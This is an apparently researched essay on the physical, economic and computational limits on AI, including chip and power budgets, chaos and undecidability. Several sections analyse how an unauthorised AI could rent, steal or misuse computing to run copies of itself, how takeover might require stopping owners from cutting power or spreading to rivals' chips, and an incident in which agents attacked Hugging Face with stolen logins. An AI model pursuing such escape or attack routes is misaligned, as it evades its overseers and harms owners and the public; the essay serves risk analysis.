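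The human brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so the laws of physics must allow a system with near-human ability to run on that little. If 10^15 FLOP per second is enough for such a system, a machine as efficient as a Rubin rack would need about 180 watts to supply it. At the Landauer ceiling on efficiency, the same computation would take about 30 millionths of a watt. Carlsmith adds that the machine would also need enough memory, fast connections and the right software, which may be very hard to create. These are engineering problems, as is supplying chips and electricity for large numbers of copies.

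### Faster thinking

Physics also allows machines to think much faster than people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people even on 2025 hardware. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if the work of one firing took a thousand switches in sequence, a transistor that switches a billion times a second could do that work a million times a second, or 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

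The arithmetic is correct, and they say they aren't predicting how many switches it would take to simulate a neuron fully. But current AI systems don't spend most of their time waiting for transistors to switch. To write each word, a language model has to fetch the weights it uses from memory. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads 19.2 terabytes a second, so reading it all once takes 15 milliseconds. A model that filled the chip and used every weight for every word would write fewer than 70 words a second in a single conversation. That is far faster than anyone talks, but nowhere near 10,000 times faster. Designers can raise the speed by spreading a model over many chips or by using only some of its weights for each word. The transistor comparison therefore shows what a very different machine might do, but is poor evidence about the systems of the next few years.

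### The speed of light

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. Ho and colleagues calculate that it covers only 16 centimetres in one tick of an H100 chip's clock, which is one reason chips have to be small and close together.

The far side of the Earth is half the planet's circumference away, or about 20,000 kilometres. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to get there, and a reply takes at least as long to come back. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, each leg takes about 100 milliseconds.

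Suppose that a single model needs 100 stages to produce a word and that each stage has to wait for the one before. If the stages are on chips two metres apart, the travel time of light adds less than a microsecond per word. If they alternate between opposite sides of the globe, it adds 6.7 seconds. A model spread over the whole planet would therefore be extremely slow unless it did almost all of its computation in one place. Better engineering, including faster chips, can't remove the delay, because no signal can travel faster than light.

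Separate copies don't have this problem. Each does its own computing in its own data centre and sends messages only when it has information to share. A round-trip delay of a seventh of a second barely slows an agent that takes several seconds to compose a message. The agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated through a message board, where a delay of that size would hardly have mattered. The millions of copies that Karnofsky imagines could be spread across several continents with almost no loss. The argument that numbers can take the place of superior intelligence doesn't depend on building a single planet-sized intelligence, for which the speed of light is a serious obstacle.

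### How much room there may be

In a note published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues combined the energy ceiling with estimates for software and production to see how far AI could advance if only physics limited it. They estimated that effective compute could grow by about 13 orders of magnitude through software, 6 through chip technology, and 5 through producing more chips and powering them with energy captured on Earth, for a total of 24. Capturing all of the Sun's energy would add another 9.

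The estimate for production is the simplest. It assumes that AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, that this share might rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying 100 by 3,000 gives a factor of 300,000. The estimate for chips is the Landauer gap, but today's kind of chip can close only about two orders of magnitude of it.

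Software makes the largest contribution and is the least certain estimate. Davidson and colleagues started with the computation a brain does over a lifetime of learning, which they put at 10^24 FLOP, or about 32 years at 10^15 FLOP per second. They then guessed that OpenAI would use 10^29 FLOP to train the unreleased GPT-6. If each of those operations were as useful as one of the brain's, a person would learn with 100,000 times less computation, so software could still improve by at least five orders of magnitude. They added another 4 to 12 because the brain is hardly the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and the brain evolved under biological constraints that software doesn't have. The total was 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, and they used the midpoint, 13.

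Carlsmith's range for the brain would by itself move the starting point by two orders of magnitude in either direction, and a wrong guess about GPT-6 would also move it. The further 4 to 12 orders of magnitude came from work that Davidson had not yet published. The paper calls itself a "rough research note" and expresses less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. Its final range is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, so the highest estimate is 100 million times the lowest.

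Developers have often had to multiply computing power many times over for each steady improvement in a model, so a ten-trillion-fold gain in effective compute would not make a system ten trillion times as clever. Nobody knows how ability will grow over such a range, and Davidson and colleagues say that progress could slow long before it reached a physical limit. Their estimates are good evidence that physics won't stop AI near the human level, but they give no reason to expect AI to come close to the physical limits.

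### The case that practical gains are nearly over

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who has worked on making AI models run efficiently, thinks the theoretical room for improvement is irrelevant. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) starts from the fact that a computer has to move information as well as process it. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the numbers still have to travel from memory to where the chip uses them, and a larger memory is on average further away. He says engineers could easily build a chip with enormous arithmetic power, but its memory couldn't supply data fast enough to keep up.

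He also argues that graphics chips stopped improving in performance for their cost around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time gains, such as special circuits for AI arithmetic, faster memory and less precise numbers. They have gone from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit, and he thinks any further step would lose as much as it gained. He expected improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027. Because each further advance in AI takes exponentially more resources, he expected scaling to last only one or perhaps two more years.

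Rubin's specifications support part of this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the power of one chip at 2.3 kilowatts. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, only about a quarter more than the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Rubin does 4-bit training 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, the previous generation. But Sharma puts the power of a Blackwell chip at about one kilowatt, so much of the extra speed comes from using more than twice the power.

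Efficiency depends on more than arithmetic per joule. NVIDIA claims that a Rubin rack can produce up to ten times as much text per megawatt as a Blackwell rack, partly because it moves data faster. This is a manufacturer's projection for one model under favourable conditions, and the gain comes from the kind of rack-level improvement that Dettmers expected to run out soon. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the computer scientist Dan Fu replied to him that developers still leave much of their hardware's performance unused. Even if Dettmers is right that chips have few easy gains left, he could be wrong that their owners have already got most of what they can out of them.

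Even if chips stopped improving, AI might still advance quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a figure they round down after multiplying three yearly gains: hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing for the same money, spending rises 2.5-fold and software becomes three times as efficient. Without the hardware gain, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year. Dettmers would answer that spending can't keep rising that fast and that new ideas in software also bring diminishing returns. He is probably right about spending, since no company can more than double its budget every year for long.

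His comparison with biology is less convincing. He argues that human brains are as large as they can be, because a pregnant woman could not eat enough to feed her own brain and her baby's if both were bigger, and that computers are close to a similar limit. But a limit set by how much one person can eat is weak evidence of a limit on machines that can draw on a power station.

Even if Dettmers is right, his argument is mainly about superintelligence. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, which a near-human-level system need not be able to do. He has no doubt that existing systems are useful. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should write more than 90 per cent of code and text, and disclosed that an AI model had written more than 95 per cent of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. If hardware stopped improving, those agents would still be as capable as they are now, and could still do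 whatever harm they can do now.

### Limits without answers

Genewein and colleagues list several limits on AI besides the laws of physics. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and measurements are never perfectly precise. Some problems are too hard for any practical computer, or have no solution that a computer could find. They therefore conclude that even a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful.

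Physical limits seldom settle whether a particular feat is possible. Nobody can use them to work out whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. A feat that breaks no law of physics may still be out of reach for centuries, or it may need only a new idea.

Physical limits are little help in predicting whether an AI will cause harm, especially harm of the kinds that people have already done, which break no physical law. The Landauer limit sets the least energy that an agent could use to search a hospital's software for a flaw, but it can't be used to work out whether the flaw is there or whether someone will repair it first.

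## How many copies existing chips and power could run

Chips, memory and electricity will limit AI in this decade long before physics does. Karnofsky's argument from numbers depends on how many copies they could run. He estimated about 317 million by guessing the size of a training run in the 2030s. The same calculation for the largest known training run gives far fewer.

### The calculation for 2026

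Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That much computing would run about 16,000 copies for a year if each copy needs 10^15 FLOP per second, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the human brain, or about 160,000 copies at Karnofsky's figure of 10^14. Because copies can work all 168 hours of the week, 16,000 of them would work as many hours as about 67,000 full-time employees. That is the staff of a very large company, but far less than the sizeable share of the world's workforce that Karnofsky had in mind.

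Most of the uncertainty comes from the cost of running one copy. Nobody knows what a near-human-level copy will need, and the plausible figures differ by a factor of 10,000:

| FLOP per second per copy | Where the figure comes from | Copies for a year on 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bare arithmetic of a large language model | 1.6 million |
| 10^14 | Karnofsky's assumption | 160,000 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain | 16,000 |
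| 10^17 | Carlsmith's high estimate for the brain | 160 |

For the first row, suppose a model uses 100 billion weights to produce each word. It does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so 50 words a second take 10^13 FLOP per second. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post, quotes an estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each writing ten words a second. In that estimate, each copy needs similarly little computing. Training GPT-4 took much less computing than training Grok 4, so the small amount needed to run each copy is the main reason that this number is so much higher than 16,000.

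Counting only arithmetic underestimates the hardware an agent needs, because the agent must also keep everything it has read so far available. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents processed 7.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in August, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. More than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens were text the service had already stored. Stored text needs little new arithmetic, but it takes up memory that another copy could have used. If each agent's stored text filled 10 gigabytes, one of NVIDIA's Rubin chips could hold at most 28 agents, however fast it was, and fewer once the model's weights were loaded.

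### Counting chips

The computation used in a training run is also a poor measure of how much computing power a large company owns. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, New Carlisle would perform about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, or 44 times the computation used to train Grok 4. In theory, it could run 700,000 copies at 10^15 FLOP per second each.

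Chips rarely run at full speed, so an estimate that doesn't count FLOPs is a useful check on this number. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated how many AI chips could be made with the fast memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027, because memory supply limits chip production. Using tests of how fast chips serve models, Li's full report estimated that these chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on today's most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Cheaper models would allow billions of agents.

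A rough conversion scales this down to one data centre, New Carlisle. The world had chips equal to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), but new sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year (Epoch AI, *AI chips*). Depending on which rate holds, chips shipped in the three years will equal 100 to 160 million H100s. Each H100's worth of computing would then support 0.2 to 1.7 agents, so New Carlisle could run about 140,000 to 1.2 million.

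Those counts may be too high. Epoch AI also publishes an index that estimates how many agents' requests a chip can handle at once. When Epoch tested the index on an open model called Kimi K3, NVIDIA's GB300 chip produced only about half the predicted output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. An error of that size would halve the numbers for New Carlisle but leave them far above 16,000.

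Reported numbers of agents are consistent with this. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working in parallel in a single test on the ExploitGym benchmark in July 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running a year earlier. So a leading company can already put tens of thousands of agents on one job, and it probably has the hardware for hundreds of thousands.

Karnofsky's 317 million is less than twice the top of Li's range, so it isn't absurd as a worldwide total at the end of 2027. But the chips in that total belong to rival companies in several countries, and their owners will use many of them to train new models instead of running old ones.

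### Amodei's millions

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that the resources used to train a "powerful AI" could run "millions of instances" of it. Amodei thought this matched the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. Each instance would be better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and would work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

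Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Two more years of that growth after Grok 4, released in July 2025, would bring the largest training run to about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP by mid-2027. That is enough computing to run 400,000 copies for a year at 10^15 FLOP per second each, or 4 million at 10^14. Training usually takes months rather than a year, so the chips used for it could run perhaps three times as many copies at once. If the trend holds, Amodei's millions of copies are plausible for 2027. That is in some doubt, because Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in 2026, which means either that growth has slowed or that developers now disclose too little to tell.

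His speeds are harder to reach. *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 to support the *AI 2027* scenario, equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, which makes human speed about 10 words a second. A million copies at 50 times human speed would write as much as 50 million copies at human speed. They would probably need more hardware than the 50 million slower copies, because a chip answering one conversation very quickly can't serve as many others at the same time.

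The same forecast expects a leading company to be running about a million copies at that speed by the end of 2027, using only 6 per cent of its computing power. But it assumes large gains in software efficiency before then, and chips designed specially for running models. The hardware on order could support the number of copies Amodei predicts, though only at the speed and ability of today's models. The greater speed and ability he predicts depend on software advances, which can't be forecast from chip sales.

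### Whether the first copies will be few

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, thinks there may be far fewer copies at first than Amodei expects. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for longer thinking every time a model answers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that the first human-level models will have less impact if developers keep relying on longer thinking to improve them. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing as it would have if the gains had come from training, the same chips could run only 1 per cent as many copies. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also argues that this approach may reduce the number of copies and raise the price of the first human-level systems. Such a system might cost more than the people it could replace, so its owner would save it for the most valuable work.

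*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes later work in which Ord attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to using much more computing each time a model runs.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of Ord's analysis but disputes how long the expense will last, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly. Epoch AI estimates that this cost falls ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found very rapid falls, but warns that much of the progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models. Prices also reflect discounts and competition between sellers, so they may fall faster than the amount of computing required. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year.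 At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that models use more computing partly because they now do larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. AI becomes less competitive with people only if the cost of the same task rises. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably didn't depend on such increases.

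Ord and his critics are mostly talking about different dates. If the first near-human-level system needs 100 times as much computing per copy as today's agents, continued growth at recent rates would make up the difference in about 21 months. Genewein and colleagues put the yearly gain in software efficiency for running models at about threefold. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, much faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing. Together, the threefold and 4.6-fold gains would raise the possible number of copies about 14-fold a year. Growth in capacity will probably slow, because the latest change of chip design brought an unusually large gain. Epoch AI rates the GB300 at eight times the older H200 in its index, but expects only a 2.2-fold gain from the GB300's successor.

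So Ord is probably right about the first year or two, and Epoch AI about the years after that. An early shortage of copies would give people time to study a near-human-level system while it was still expensive to run. However, its developer would have it first, and might use those few copies to make the next ones cheaper.

### Memory, power and money

Most of the supply is still to come and could be delayed. Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could keep chips out of use after they have shipped. Memory is also scarce. It makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, and the manufacturer Micron expects general memory shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

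The AI chips that existed in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. The New Carlisle data center has about 1.1 gigawatts. Based on the earlier estimate of how many agents it could run, each agent would use roughly 1 to 8 kilowatts, or 50 to 400 times as much as a human brain. A million agents would need the output of one to eight large nuclear reactors.

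Electricity may nevertheless be easier to find than chips. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in a 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that the United States will have no trouble supplying the power. He expects the tightest limit by 2030 to be the supply of machines from ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment is used to print the most advanced chips. Nobody could increase that supply quickly, not even a government or an AI system with a great deal of money.

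Cost limits the number of buyers, since a one-gigawatt data centre takes about $38 billion to build and equip. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The expense also concentrates the chips in a few places. Since 2022, 72 per cent of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

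### What an unauthorised system could obtain

Because all these chips have owners, an AI system could run copies of itself without permission only by renting computing power, stealing it, or misusing the computers it was already running on. Researchers call renting or stealing computing power in this way "rogue replication" when the copies then earn money and pay for more copies.

Patel's interviewer put the price of renting a gigawatt of computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. If each agent uses 1 to 8 kilowatts, running one day and night would cost about $9,000 to $100,000 a year. A system with $10 million could pay for 100 to 1,100 copies for a year. A million copies would cost $9 billion to $100 billion a year, while Anthropic now spends at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. These prices are for renting on an enormous scale, and small customers would pay more.

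In principle the copies could earn enough to pay for their own computing. The same range works out at about $1 to $11 an hour, and skilled people earn more than that for work on a computer. But customers can hire a legitimate copy of a similar model, so competition will push the price of such work down towards the cost of the computing, leaving the unauthorised copies little money for growth. Crime might bring in more, but it would also attract the attention of banks and the police. Stopping the copies from paying for large amounts of computing is probably easier than stopping them from earning the money.

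Stealing computing power avoids paying for it, but most computers can't run a frontier model. Developers seldom publish the size of their best models, but one with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, would take up 500 gigabytes. That is more than the memory of six H100s, and the model would need further memory to process text. A good home graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes. Spreading the model over 16 such cards in different houses would make it very slow, because the cards would have to exchange messages over the internet to produce each word. A criminal can send spam from a million hijacked home computers, but a frontier model needs servers with several powerful chips wired closely together, and people monitor those servers much more carefully.

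Instead of copying itself, a system could download a model with openly published weights and put it to work, without having to steal any weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. These helpers might not share the system's goals, and the best of them also need expensive hardware. Ord concludes that securing a model's weights against theft matters less if each copy needs a lot of computing, since a thief without many chips can't run many copies.

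The more computing power the copies used, the easier they would be to notice. A few hundred agents might use one megawatt, about a ten-thousandth of the power that the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. A cloud company would have no reason to notice a customer of that size if the payments looked normal. One per cent of the world's supply would be about 100 megawatts and cost over $1 billion a year, and sellers know who their customers of that size are. Chips are also becoming harder to get. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts a shortage soon, particularly for agents' long tasks, and higher prices for the most capable models. In a shortage, someone is usually waiting for every chip and will complain if unauthorised work is using it.

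A misbehaving system can most easily have many copies if its owner is already running them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's chips, so they did not have to rent a server, and OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the agents were responsible. A developer can run far more copies than an unauthorised system could rent. It can also switch them all off together, but that protects people only if it finds out in time what the copies are doing.

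### The sizes of harm that these numbers allow

About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. An unauthorised system could afford to rent enough computing power to run that many, so a contained incident is possible. A costly disruption might not require more agents. Its size would depend mainly on which computers the agents got into and how many other services relied on those computers.

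The risk of mass deaths depends less on the number of copies than on whether they have access to anything dangerous or help someone who does. A single copy could be enough if it gave the right help to someone with a laboratory.

The number of copies matters most in a takeover, and rented or stolen computing could run far fewer than Karnofsky describes. A leading developer's own machines could plausibly run millions of copies by the end of 2027, as many as the population of a small country. Those copies would all run in a few dozen buildings, where the owners could cut the power. To survive a determined attempt to stop them, the copies would have to keep those owners from acting, or spread to the chips of rival companies and governments before anyone noticed.

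The limits on an unauthorised system will also loosen. If the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling fourfold a year, the $10 million that rents a few hundred copies today will rent 64 times as many in three years. Those copies will be no more capable than today's agents, and the people trying to catch them should have much better systems by then. But a hospital still using its 2026 software will face thousands of agents, where it might face hundreds now.

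## What more computing cannot predict or solve

An AI system with plenty of chips could use far more computing on each decision than it does now, but this helps only where calculation can produce an answer. Nobody can predict chaotic systems far ahead. Some problems have too many possible solutions to check, and some kinds of question have no general method for answering them. These limits would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a near-human-level system. But an AI that can't predict everything may still be able to do a lot of damage.

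### Errors that grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially with time. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error of δ and can put up with an error of Δ in the forecast. If errors grow at a rate λ, the forecast stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better measurement makes δ smaller, but because of the logarithm, even large improvements in accuracy extend the forecast only slightly. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by about 20 days. To extend it by a year, they would have to be about 10^55 times as accurate. Two days is slightly generous for weather, since *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports doubling times of about 33 to 37 hours in AI weather models.

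Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits some skills, however intelligent the system. They wrote the paper for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. One of the group's examples is pinball. Each time the ball hits a disk, its position becomes about five times as uncertain. AI Impacts calculates that after 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. A player who could judge the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces. Measuring a million times more accurately would gain the player only eight or nine more bounces, and no instrument could measure much more accurately than that.

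### How far ahead anyone can know the weather

For weather, even the formula may overstate how far ahead we can predict, because it assumes that errors at every scale grow at the same rate. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors at smaller scales grow faster. An error in the position of a cloud doubles faster than an error in the position of a storm, and an error in the eddies inside the cloud doubles faster still.

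*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains the consequence with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes adds only 3.5 days, because errors in the smaller details that the model now includes grow twice as fast. The next halving adds 1.75 days. The sum 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … never exceeds 14 days, however small the boxes become. Lorenz described a forecast period "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". If he was right, a thousandfold improvement would not yield the 20 days that the formula predicts. Palmer adds that nobody has proved whether the equations of fluid motion behave this way.

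*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) suggests that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to work backwards from the weather of 2020 and find the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts. Their changes to the starting conditions were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. These changes reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

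Nobody could have made those forecasts in 2020, however, because the method requires knowing how the weather turned out. Some of the improvement also came from cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

AI weather models are also poor evidence about the butterfly effect, because they don't reproduce it. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors poorly. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the failure to training data that leave out small, fast movements of the air. They also found that this omission helps the models forecast further ahead.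 The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time stays skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time shows something closer to a butterfly effect and stays skilful for only 2 days.

The limit for forecasting day-to-day weather may be two weeks, or it may be more than four weeks. Either limit would rule out a plan that depends on predicting the weather on a particular day next year.

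### Predicting people

Most plans for gaining power depend on people more than on the weather. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments on whether brains are chaotic and concludes that they sometimes are. When researchers flashed a light at a retina fewer than nine times a second, its response repeated with every flash. Above 15 flashes a second, the response became chaotic. Single neurons and small networks can also be either regular or chaotic. The evidence for whole brains is less clear, because researchers disagree about whether ordinary recordings of brain activity show chaos or noise.

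Where a brain is chaotic, tiny uncertainties grow large in less than a second, so even a nearly perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a story about an AI system locked in a box. The system says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that kills everyone. The paper calls such stories ridiculous because the chain would pass through many things that no intelligence could predict.

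AI Impacts also suggests, less convincingly, that people may be harder to manipulate than is often feared, because a system couldn't test its words on an accurate simulation of its victim. Con artists can't do that either, but they know how people tend to behave, watch how each victim reacts, and try someone else if they fail. An agent that sent the same false invoice to 10,000 companies wouldn't need to know which would pay.

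### Too many possibilities to check

Other problems are hard even when nothing about them is uncertain. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest tour that visits 20 cities and returns to the start. He can go first to any of 19 cities, then to any of the remaining 18, and so on, which gives 19! possible orders. Each tour is the same length in reverse, so he has to compare only half of these, or about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would take almost two years to check them all. In the same time, a computer a million times as fast could check every tour for at most 24 cities.

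Computer scientists call this problem NP-hard. They know of no method that always finds the shortest tour on a large map quickly, and most think none exists. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, an essay on an online forum, points out that no AI system could beat such limits where they exist, though mathematicians have proved few of them.

Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that there was no shorter one. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, so they couldn't check them one by one. They calculated a length that no tour could beat, used it to rule out huge groups of tours at once, and raised it until it equalled the length of the best tour they had found. The theory describes the worst possible map, and this one was much easier. Most people don't need the shortest route anyway. A delivery company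 would be happy with one that is 2 per cent longer, which ordinary software can find quickly.

AI models have overcome similar obstacles in forecasting the weather and predicting protein shapes by learning from examples. One way to forecast the weather is to find a past day almost identical to today and predict that the same weather will follow. By one estimate, this would take about 10^30 years of records. As Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain, AI models learn general patterns instead, and about 40 years of records have been enough for them to outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. A protein is a chain that could fold in an astronomical number of ways, and finding its best shape is NP-hard even in simplified versions of the problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold nevertheless predicts the shapes of many natural proteins accurately, after learning from shapes that laboratories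 had already measured.

Computational complexity protects best where people have deliberately chosen a hard problem, as in encryption. Designers of encryption look for problems that would take impossibly long to solve without the key in nearly every case, not just the worst. A near-human-level system is unlikely to break good encryption by calculation, since the best human experts can't. But encryption doesn't keep out an intruder who has the password, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face stole login details.

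### No test for every program

People would like proof that a powerful system is harmless before they switch it on. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no procedure can provide such proof for every program. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result about whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Turing's result can be explained with an imaginary checker that always predicts correctly whether a program will stop. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, it runs for ever, and if the checker predicts that it will run for ever, it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so there can be no such checker. The proof about harm then takes four steps:

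1. Suppose that a harm checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any ordinary program, and write a new one that first runs the ordinary program in isolation and then, if that program stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful if, and only if, the ordinary program stops.
4. The harm checker could therefore be used to find out whether any program stops. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the harm checker can't exist.

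Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no procedure can let a superintelligence act exactly when its actions are harmless. They assume that the superintelligence could run any program and might receive any input.

The proof applies to a checker that must give the right answer about every program, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Engineers already prove things about the software that schedules trains, by keeping the programs simple and restricting their inputs. A checker may also return "don't know", and its owner can refuse to run any program that it can't show to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, to argue that nobody could reliably tell whether a machine was intelligent. Fox (2024) disputes this in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finding that the theorem doesn't in general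 settle whether such traits are decidable.

A developer could avoid Turing's problem by stopping every run after an hour. But checking everything that a large model might do in that hour could still take far too long. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports work in progress proving that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, like the travelling salesman problem. He also argues that any definition of "harm" precise enough for a computer will leave something out. The people writing a safety test would then face the same problem as those specifying an AI's goals.

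These results are a greater obstacle to people who want guarantees about an AI system than to the system itself. A guarantee has to cover every situation the system might meet, while a system trying to break into a computer needs only one flaw in one program. If it can't work out whether a program has a flaw, it can try another. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* similarly argues that a system trying to improve itself could skip any question that took too long to answer.

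Undecidability is a poor reason to feel safe, but people can still limit what an AI does without first proving it harmless. Companies do this with new employees, whom nobody can prove harmless, by limiting what each can do alone. For AI, Young proposes physical limits that hold whatever the software does. A fuse, for example, cuts off the current without anyone having to predict what the machine was about to do.

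### Harm without foresight

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another forum essay, objects that if unpredictable events kept an AI from planning effectively, they should also keep people from achieving much, yet people build cities and win wars. The essay adds that nobody has shown that people have already found most of what is predictable. AI Impacts largely agrees. It thinks chaos reduces the advantage of greater intelligence in some tasks, but doubts that the advantage is close to zero.

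People can often control things that they can't predict. Suppose again that errors double every two days. Left alone for 60 days, an error grows about a billionfold. If someone measures the system once a day and corrects whatever error they can see, the error grows at most about 1.4-fold between corrections. People ride bicycles this way, without being able to predict the bicycle's path a minute ahead. Sometimes control doesn't even require measurements. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, can swing chaotically, but fast enough vibration will hold it upright.

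*Chaos in Humans* explains that this kind of control requires corrections that come faster than errors grow, and a controller that can act on whatever is disturbing the system. Nobody can push the atmosphere hard enough to steer the weather like this, except in small ways such as seeding clouds. Complete control of a person's brain would take precise adjustments at a microscopic scale, more than once a second. Computers are much easier to control, because their quick feedback lets an agent correct a mistake before it grows. Chaos therefore offers little protection against the kind of attack that hit Hugging Face.

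Doing damage usually takes even less foresight than staying in control. A pinball player has to keep the ball away from the places where it bounces unpredictably, but can lose it without predicting any bounces. There are far more ways for a hospital's computers to fail than to work, and an intruder who wants them to fail doesn't have to choose one in advance. Harm can also happen because nobody foresaw it. Fox recalls a faulty trading program that lost the Knight Capital Group $460 million in 45 minutes. The difficulty of predicting financial markets did not limit that loss.

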